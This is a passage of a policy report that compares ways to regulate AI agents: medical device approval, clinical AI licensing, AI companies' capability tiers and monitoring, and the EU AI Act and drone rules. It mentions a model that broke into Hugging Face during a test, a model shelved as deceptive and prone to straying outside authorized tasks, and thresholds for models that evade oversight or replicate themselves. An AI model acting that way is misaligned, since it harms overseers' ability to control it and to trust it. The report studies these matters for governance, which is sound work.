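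For an AI agent, the hard part would be describing the change. "Retrain on more images from this camera" is specific enough to test, but "Replace the language model with next year's" could alter everything the agent does, including things nobody measured. Carra, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) raise a similar doubt in *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* about language models, whose new versions often have larger training sets and a different architecture. A plan could still cover such a replacement if it required the full set of tests for each listed task, though it would then save more of the regulator's time than the developer's.

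### Off-label use

Off-label use means using an authorized product for a purpose or patient outside its indications. For example, a family doctor may run IDx-DR on a 19-year-old with diabetes, because US law leaves such decisions to clinicians treating their own patients, but the company may not advertise the system for teenagers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company's knowledge that doctors use its device this way does not by itself prove that the company intends that use.

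*Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation*, published on FDA Law Blog, defends this division of labour. It argues that without it, FDA-approved labels would rigidly fix how doctors use devices, which nobody should want. The argument is strongest for rare diseases and for children, where a company may never find it worthwhile to run a trial.

Most available figures are for drugs. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that 21 percent of the use of common drugs in the United States in 2001 was off-label, and that about 73 percent of that off-label use had little or no scientific support. Eguale and colleagues (2016) studied Canadian adults in primary care and found that adverse drug events were 44 percent more frequent with off-label use than with approved use. When strong evidence supported the off-label use,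 the rate was about the same as for approved uses. Doctors' freedom to depart from the label is therefore valuable but risky, and the quality of the evidence seems to matter more than the label itself. Off-label use of devices may follow a different pattern, since a screening test rarely harms anyone as directly as a drug does.

### Who would play the clinician's part for an agent?

A doctor who uses a device off-label has examined the patient, can lose their licence, and may be sued if the patient is harmed. None of this would be true of an AI agent that departed from its own list. Allowing it to do so would also defeat the purpose of the list, because no one can rely on limits that the agent may override whenever it judges best.

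The developer could take over part of the role. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review of eye-care systems, notes that the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, and calls the arrangement "innovative but exceptional". This gives an injured patient someone to sue, but it doesn't give the clinic anyone who can decide that an unlisted use is right for a particular patient.

An employee of the deployer is the more natural candidate to grant exceptions. The refund agent already passes a request for 210 euros to an employee, who can approve the extra 10 euros and answer for the decision. But no professional board oversees a shop assistant, who may have less information about the case than the agent has. Someone who approves 400 exceptions a day is also hardly exercising judgement. The deployer therefore has to name who may grant exceptions, keep exceptions few enough that each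 gets real attention, and add a new entry to the list of uses when the same exception keeps recurring.

### Generative and agentic devices in late 2026

The intended use decides which rules apply, as Carra and colleagues explain, so a general-purpose language model does not become a medical device just because patients ask it about their symptoms. Once a company offers a model for a medical purpose, however, the regulator faces a nearly unlimited set of questions that the model might be asked. A trial can count how often each of IDx-DR's three possible outputs is right, but no trial can do that for a chatbot that advises doctors on any patient.

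In January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. One consideration is whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the result is lighter oversight for tools whose analysis clinicians can review themselves. The case for lighter oversight is much weaker for an agent that orders tests itself.

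On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with comments due by 19 October. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper is not guidance and changes no policy, so the existing routes still apply. The FDA mentions uncertainty about where a device's intended use ends as one of the risks. It would rate a device's function partly by how independently the function acts, from giving information to acting without supervision. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives prescribing medication as an example of the most independent kind of function.

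The paper also discusses a possible "competency assessment", which would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would make it easier to authorize systems with a wide range of outputs, but some errors would reach patients before the FDA found them. For agents, the FDA asks whether a series of autonomous steps, the use of outside tools and fewer chances for human review call for extra evaluation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists these as questions for the public, and the FDA does not commit to an answer in the paper.

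The paper also discusses letting the developer of a general-purpose model used in many medical products file confidential information about it once. Device makers could refer to that file in their own applications, so the FDA would reuse the evidence about the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorize the model for any device use, and each device maker would still have to prove its product safe and effective.

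### Licensing clinical AI like a doctor

Trang (2025), in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, describes a proposal by four health policy experts to replace device approval for clinical AI with something closer to a medical licence. The developer would obtain a licence for the base model, and the licensing authority would set the model's scope of practice. The model would have to reach minimum scores within that scope, then go through a period of supervised practice in an accredited clinic. Afterwards it might be retested regularly, and a board might hear complaints about it.

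One argument for this is that the present system is limited. The FDA has approved more than 1,000 devices that use AI, yet adoption appears low, and the device rules do not cover many of the generative tools that hospitals most want. A doctor's licence also works well in unforeseen situations. Nobody lists every complaint a new doctor may treat, because training and exams are supposed to show that the doctor can cope with most of them and will ask for help with the rest.

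Examination results are weaker evidence of wider competence for AI than for people. A person who passes medical examinations has almost certainly also learned to notice that a patient is drunk or that two records belong to different people. A model may answer the examination questions better and still miss such things. The evidence on medical agents does not yet show how often this happens. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies and found mostly public benchmarks, simulations, old data and small expert evaluations, few of which could support a general licence.

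Supervised practice would supply better evidence, but it would have to be long. If a model handles 3,000 supervised cases without a serious error, we can be 95 percent confident only that its rate of serious errors is below roughly 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a doctor with a few thousand appointments a year might make a few serious errors annually, while a model that sees a million patients could make up to 1,000, and they may all be of the same kind. Suspending the model would also remove help from every clinic at once, so a complaints board might hesitate to do it.

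Licensing also depends on the holder staying the same. Doctors change slowly, but a developer can replace a model overnight, so the authority would have to decide which updates need a new examination. Losing a licence ends a doctor's livelihood, but a model has no livelihood to lose, so the penalty would have to fall on the developer.

Medicine does not rely on general licences alone. A US surgeon's licence covers medicine broadly, but a hospital separately decides which procedures that surgeon may perform there, often after reviewing past cases. The experts' "scope of practice" could limit an AI system in a similar way if the authority wrote it narrowly enough. For a system with one task, such as IDx-DR, a trial of that task gives clearer evidence than any licence would. The licensing plan is more useful for assistants that take an open-ended range of questions, and its supervised period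 would be worth adopting even if the FDA kept its current routes.

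## How do capability tiers work, and how have they changed?

A device maker can run a trial of one task, but a company that releases a general-purpose model can't do that for every use its customers will find. The large AI companies therefore pick a few possible disasters, assess whether a model could help cause one, and base their safeguards on the answer. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. By early 2026 eleven other companies had followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research group.

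### The commitment step by step

Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a certain ability, the company must have certain safeguards. For biological weapons, the steps are:

1. Name the dangerous ability. Here it is helping someone make and use a weapon that could kill huge numbers of people.
2. Set a threshold. Anthropic's current one is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree.
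3. Test for the ability, with a safety margin. The alarm has to sound before a model reaches the threshold, because the next version may be much stronger.
4. Apply the safeguards before release. These include filters that block dangerous answers, and security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
5. If the safeguards aren't ready, hold the model back until they are.

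The 2023 policy sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the language models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to fill them in later.

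Anthropic had to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and to leave a sixfold safety buffer. If models become dangerous at an effective compute of D, the tests must trigger a warning at D/6. A model just below that level can grow fourfold before its next test, which takes it to 4D/6, or two-thirds of D, so the company still has time to act.

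This works only if someone knows what test score a model will get at D/6. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk minimal, probably rightly for the models of 2024, but it could not measure the buffer as precisely as the sixfold figure implied.

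### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced fixed tests with an affirmative case, an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests might miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. An affirmative case resembles the safety case that a carmaker submits, except that Anthropic both wrote the argument and decided whether it was good enough. Outsiders can check a fixed test by rerunning it, but they need expertise and access to check an argument.

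The same version changed the response to autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and keep running without help. Under the 2023 policy, this ability automatically triggered stricter safeguards. The new version made it a checkpoint that prompted more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought models at that level needed ASL-3 safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

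From then on, "ASL" referred to sets of safeguards rather than models, so Anthropic could apply strong safeguards to a model's biological knowledge and ordinary ones to the rest. In 2024 the policy also began to take some account of the situation in which a model was used. A model on general release had to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards. For internal use and sufficiently trusted customers, access controls and monitoring were enough.

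In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time its models reached the level below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". That seems right, because a model may be very capable in biology and mediocre at programming. Assigning it a single level would make the safeguards too strict for programming or too weak for biology.

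It also became harder to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the levels

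Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 no longer sets out escalating levels with safeguards for each. It also omits the promise that opened Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund add that a single threshold, roughly the old AI R&D-5, replaced AI R&D-4. Anthropic had been struggling to rule out that its models had reached the lower threshold, though the timing alone doesn't prove that this was why it adopted a higher one.

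One of Anthropic's reasons was that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

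Another reason was the difficulty of meeting the strictest security standards. A report by RAND, a research institute, describes the highest standard of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that a company that stops alone achieves little, because its rivals would carry on, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company would lose its ability to do safety research.

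The ambiguity is a more serious problem for tiers as a method than competition is, because it would remain even if every company cooperated. Competition weakens any voluntary rule. A company that promised to let its agents work only in listed situations would also be under pressure to add entries when a rival did.

The change left existing safeguards in place, but Williams and Freund, who speak for themselves and not for GovAI, were at first "rather negative" about it. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and earlier versions of the policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They also note that the old rules gave the company a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed.

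In return, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months that also covers some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund value both, although the company still evaluates its own work. They conclude that admitting constraints is better than keeping promises nobody will follow. This seems reasonable, but the old promise also attached a consequence to a finding. Anthropic can now conclude in a Risk Report that the risk is high and still release the model, provided it explains why.

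### The version in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Its main table is headed "Capability or usage threshold" and has four entries. For each entry, Anthropic gives its own plan and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

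| Threshold | What someone has to establish | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Whether a model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Whether a model can replace scarce, world-leading specialists for a well-funded team | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection |
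| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | How far people rely on a system, what it can access, and whether it can act alone and deceive | Report on abilities, behaviour, monitoring and the level of risk |
| Automated research | Whether AI could replace the research staff or has doubled the pace of progress | Do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and test models' alignment |

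A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The entry on such systems applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that has a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge. Reliance and access depend on how a model is deployed, so testing the model cannot reveal them.

Suppose the online retailer uses a model to issue refunds of up to 200 euros, and an AI company uses the same model to edit the code that trains the model's successor and to help analyse the successor's safety tests. Only the AI company's use comes near the threshold. The company could also cross it without a new model, by giving an existing agent permission to change the training system.

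This part of the policy therefore works like a situation rule, since it depends on the setting and the tools, but unlike a situation list, it forbids nothing by default. A system that meets the description may keep working, and Anthropic itself plans to report on it. The industry-wide recommendation is closer to a list entry. It suggests restricting what AI systems may do inside a company, dividing up their access and reviewing their code, alongside tests of what they can do.

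A company can establish an agent's access fairly easily by looking up its permissions. Reliance is vaguer, and the policy gives no figure for it. Outsiders may have to trust the company's account of both. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August 2026 report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

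The entry on automated research is the most exact. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. If normal progress multiplies effective compute by *g* in a year, progress at double the pace multiplies it by *g*². In Anthropic's example, three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient make *g* = 9, so the threshold is an 81-fold increase in a year, not 18-fold.

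The pace must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further. Version 3.4 adds that a steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One difficulty is that the threshold describes a whole company's pace, which depends on its staff and chips as well as any model's ability.

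### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four levels of risk when it was first published in December 2023. The April 2025 version has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier is rated High and needs adequate safeguards before release. If it could create new ways of causing severe harm, it is rated Critical and also needs safeguards during development.

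Google DeepMind calls its tiers Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and AI research. Early-warning tests are meant to flag a model before it reaches a level. Once a model reaches one, the company is expected to tighten security for the model's weights and make a safety case before release. For some AI-research levels, the company also wants a safety case before large-scale internal use.

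OpenAI and Google DeepMind both once treated autonomy as a danger in its own right. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked it as a separate category, but in 2025 OpenAI moved long-range autonomy to a list of subjects for further research. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves. The 2025 version instead covers models that understand their situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. Together with Anthropic's checkpoint, these changes are a clear move away from a general threshold for autonomy.

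Autonomy still matters in the thresholds for particular dangers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them "without a person guiding each step". Tying autonomy to a specific danger is sensible, since a calculator agent may run all day without harming anyone. But none of these thresholds determines how long an ordinary business agent may work unsupervised, so the deployer has to decide.

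OpenAI also varies its safeguards by setting. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. During internal use, it tests their alignment and watches their behaviour closely. At release, it also guards against misuse.

### What triggers the laws in California and New York

Two American states have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish policies of this kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. They must publish a safety framework that explains their capability thresholds, and they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure and takes effect on 1 January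 2027. The news site *The Paypers* reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and that a first violation can cost up to a million dollars.

Neither state sets the capability thresholds itself. California can penalize a company for breaking its own published framework, which gives the company some reason to promise little. Anthropic addresses these laws partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can change the RSP without necessarily changing its legal obligations.

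### Anthropic's research threshold in 2026

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report had used a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic's next report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models of 15 July had not crossed the threshold.

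METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the outcome of a rule that relies on that difference will depend on who makes the estimate.

METR published a wider study on 5 November. Its team had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed some 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR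 included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the threshold had apparently already been crossed.

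On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that the company had met the threshold, based on its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models rather than on what it had seen current models do. Both statements can be true, because a company may expect to double its pace before any single model has shown that it can do so.

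Acting on expectations is reasonable. As Zinner points out, by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is over. A forecast can serve the same purpose as the old sixfold buffer. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check, since the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

The consequences are also much milder than under the original policy. Anthropic plans more security research, fuller logs and better alignment tests. It had already finished one of these measures, an automated method of finding ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons, on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model past this threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such evidence is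 hard to imagine when several companies are so close in capability. The policy also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model, but it is unclear whether this applies while the models are still only expected. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications".

### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI's thresholds had more visible effects. On 18 August it announced that Astra, a model still in development, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated its capabilities. A basic weakness of tiers is that a safeguard that depends on a model's rating isn't applied if the rating is too low.

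OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and began to rewrite its framework. New monitoring checks every token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20 percent to computing costs. OpenAI required it for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, on all models at least as capable as one called Sol. It also applied the monitoring whenever Astra used tools, so the requirement depended on use as well as capability. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed Astra as its first Critical model.

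Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026) quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. A capability rating would not have revealed these behavioural faults. They may matter more than an agent's tier, because a list of permitted situations offers little protection if the agent ignores it.

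## Which laws already use both methods?

Two EU laws combine the methods more systematically than the AI companies' policies, which started from capability and added conditions about use later. The AI Act regulates AI systems by purpose and general-purpose models by capability. The drone rules allow low-risk flights without permission, list some riskier flights that need only a declaration, and require a risk assessment for most others.

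### The two tracks of the AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by their intended purpose, which the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act bans some practices and attaches duties to high-risk uses. Most other uses are unregulated under the Act, apart from some transparency rules.

The newest bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and cover systems that produce realistic intimate images of a person without consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system intended for this. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, it also may not sell a system whose design or capabilities make such material a foreseeable result, unless the system has reasonable safeguards. So even the bans include a rule about capability, and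 an image generator may need safeguards whatever its maker intends.

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its purpose falls within Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses in each area count. The employment uses, for example, are recruiting people and managing them at work. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call this list of uses exhaustive. They also describe an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but it doesn't apply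 to systems that profile people.

Annex III lists the uses of AI that trigger duties, rather than the uses that are permitted. A system that ranks job applicants can go on sale once its provider has met the high-risk requirements, which include human oversight. The provider usually checks compliance itself, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that can need an outside assessor.

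The Act treats general-purpose models separately. According to the official text of *Article 51* on the European Commission's help site for the Act, a model poses a systemic risk if tests show "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model below that figure. Under Article 55, the developer must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply regardless of what customers use the model for.

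### How an agent falls under each track

An agent usually involves both sets of rules, because it is an AI system with a general-purpose model inside. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes this view, and Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. The purpose and the model can vary independently:

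| Agent | Duties for high-risk systems | Duties for systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds customers, using a model above the threshold | Most likely none | Yes, for the model's developer |
| Ranks job applicants, using the same model | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, for the model's developer |
| Ranks job applicants, using a small model | Yes, from December 2027 | None, unless the Commission designates the model |

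Neither set of rules requires anyone to check that the refund agent pays the right people, though other laws may partly cover this. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several laws that can apply to an agent's provider at the same time, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability.

An agent's autonomy has little effect on its classification. The draft guidelines treat a system meant to rank applicants as a listed use whether it rejects people on its own or a manager reviews every name. A person's involvement can matter only by helping to show that the system's task is minor enough for the exemption. The guidelines also treat several linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

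The 2026 amendment includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that describe which technologies an outside assessor is competent to examine. This could matter for agents in products such as medical devices, but it will make little difference to agents in recruitment or education, which don't need an outside assessor.

### Fixed boundaries and stable risks

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three assumptions that agents undermine: that one can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company involved has a clear role.

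*The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from the industry foundation AAIF, gives an example that tests the claim about boundaries. An agent that summarizes documents may be subject to few requirements under the Act. If an employer connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants, that use is high-risk, even though the underlying model has not changed.

Under the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose and so makes it high-risk becomes its provider, with all the duties that brings. Since the 2026 amendment, the original provider must give the new one technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing. But the original provider is exempt if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. Sellers of general office agents have an obvious reason to specify this, which could leave an employer with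 a provider's duties and very little of the information needed to meet them.

The case is harder when nobody decides to change the purpose. Suppose a manager asks the same agent to "help fill the vacancy", and it finds the applications, ranks them and drafts the rejections. The employer may not realize that it has started a high-risk use. Gardhouse and colleagues are therefore partly right about boundaries, because the Act can handle a change of purpose that a person makes knowingly but is poorly suited to one that an agent makes while carrying out a task.

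Their claim about stable risks seems too strong as a description of the whole Act, because providers of high-risk systems must manage risks continuously, and the voluntary code of practice for the most capable models calls for developers to test them with tools and as parts of agents. The transitional rules support the claim best. A ranking agent first sold in November 2027 would be exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changed significantly, although its users could keep connecting it to new tools and data. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Replacing the agent's language model ought to count as a significant design change, but a provider could dispute that.

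Gardhouse and colleagues also object to how the Act measures performance. Providers must declare a high-risk system's accuracy, which assumes that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. That is possible for software that detects eye disease, but "help fill the vacancy" has no agreed right answer. This is a real problem, but it comes from the breadth of the task, so any system with a task that broad would have it. Most refund requests do have a right answer, so an agent that only handles refunds could meet the requirement fairly easily.

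### Dates and amendments

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for general-purpose models already apply.

| Part of the Act | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Bans on intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
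| Duties for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk products | 2 August 2028 |

*Article 7*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the European Commission add a use to Annex III without a new law if the use falls within one of the annex's eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. The Commission must consider, among other things, how autonomously the systems act, whether a person can override them, whether anyone can reverse the result, and how much harm they have already done. It therefore takes autonomy into account when deciding what to list, although autonomy has little effect on how a provider classifies a single system.

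Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block an addition within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as overall protection doesn't fall.

The limit to eight areas could keep some harmful agents off the list. If shopping agents began to empty people's bank accounts by mistake, the Commission probably couldn't add them to the list, because ordinary shopping is not an essential service. It would have to propose a new law. The Commission has more freedom with models, since it can change the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

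### Three categories of drone flight

The EU's drone rules sort flights into three categories. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) calls them open, specific and certified.

- Open: the drone weighs less than 25 kg, stays within 120 metres of the ground and normally within the pilot's sight, keeps a safe distance from people, and neither carries dangerous goods nor drops anything. The operator needs no permission for the flight.
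- Specific: the flight breaks one of those conditions but does not need full certification. The operator needs an authorization or, for a few listed kinds of flight, only has to file a declaration.
- Certified: the drone carries people, flies over crowds, or carries dangerous goods that could seriously endanger others in an accident. The drone and its operator need certificates, and the pilot may need a licence. The aviation authority can also put another flight in this category if nothing less would make it safe enough.

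These categories rank flights by risk rather than drones by ability, so they are not quite capability tiers. A light camera drone can move from the open category to the specific one just by flying out of its pilot's sight. But the open category works much like a low tier, since anyone who stays within a few general limits may fly for almost any purpose.

### A flight on the list

The listed flights in the specific category are called standard scenarios, and they come closest to a situation list. EASA's *Standard scenarios for UAS operations in the ‘specific’ category*, the EU aviation safety agency's original proposal, presented them as a way to keep costs down for low-risk flights. STS-01 covers flights in populated places, within the pilot's sight and over ground that the operator controls. Its main conditions are:

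- Drone: a model with the class mark C5, broadcasting its identity.
- Height and speed: normally no more than 120 metres above the ground, and under 5 metres per second unless the drone is on a tether.
- Pilot: a theory certificate and practical training. The pilot may fly only one drone at a time, and not from a moving vehicle.
- People: everyone inside the controlled area has had a safety briefing and has explicitly agreed to take part.
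- Fallback: the operator has tested its emergency procedures, and the pilot can end the flight at once if the drone is about to leave its permitted airspace.

Suppose a surveyor wants to photograph the front of a city building with a 4 kg drone, flying no higher than 60 metres above a square 40 metres across. STS-01 requires a margin of at least 10 metres around the square and, for a drone of that weight and height, a further buffer of at least 15 metres. The surveyor therefore has to control an area 90 metres across, which may mean closing the street. At the same height, a drone of more than 10 kg would need a 30-metre buffer. The list defines the buffer precisely enough that anyone can check it with a tape measure.

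The surveyor then declares to the national aviation authority that the flight will meet every condition. The authority checks only that the declaration is complete. Once it confirms receipt, the surveyor may fly. The declaration is valid for two years. Denmark sends the confirmation automatically and looks at the operations manual during later inspections, according to the Danish Civil Aviation and Railway Authority's *STS*. Luxembourg requires the manual and the pilot's certificate with the declaration, according to *Standard scenarios* from its aviation authority, DAC. This light check is defensible because the conditions are specific and an inspector can verify most of them on site.

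### A flight that is not on the list

If the surveyor's drone has no C5 mark, the flight narrowly fails to qualify for STS-01. The Danish authority refers such operators to PDRA-S01, a risk assessment that regulators have already carried out for a very similar flight. The operator still needs an authorization, but EASA's *PDRA S01 V1.2* shows that much of the application consists of declaring compliance with ready-made conditions. This is a sensible way to handle flights that almost qualify, and something similar could work for an AI agent whose task is almost exactly what its list allows.

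Suppose a hospital wants to fly surgical instruments by drone to another hospital 6 km away, over a town and out of the pilot's sight. Neither standard scenario covers this flight. STS-01 requires the pilot to see the drone, and STS-02 allows flights out of sight only over controlled ground in sparsely populated areas and within 2 km of the pilot. The hospital must therefore assess the risk itself and apply for an authorization.

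The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. The operator rates the danger to people on the ground and the danger of hitting another aircraft, then lowers each rating to account for measures that reduce that danger. Together the two ratings place the flight at one of six levels, and a higher level requires stronger safeguards and better evidence that they work.

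The danger to people on the ground depends on the drone's size and how many people live under the hospital's route. To reduce it, the hospital could send the drone along a river, fly when few people are outdoors and fit a parachute. The main danger in the air might be a collision with a rescue helicopter, so the hospital could agree with both helipads to stop drone flights whenever a helicopter is due. The regulation requires an assessment of how much safety each measure adds and how strong the evidence for it is, so a parachute that has opened in a hundred test drops counts for more than one whose only evidence is a brochure. The target is a level of safety equivalent to that of manned aviation.

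If the authority finds the measures adequate, it issues an authorization that specifies the places, limits and safeguards. The hospital can't transfer the authorization and must apply again before making a significant change. If the authority refuses, it must give reasons.

An operator that makes many different flights can apply for a certificate that lets it authorize some of them itself. The authority first examines how the operator manages safety, and the operator must still assess the risk of each unlisted flight. A similar certificate could suit a deployer that needs new list entries for its agents every week, but only if the authority inspects the deployer often enough to notice when its standards slip.

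### What an applicant must do when its use is not listed

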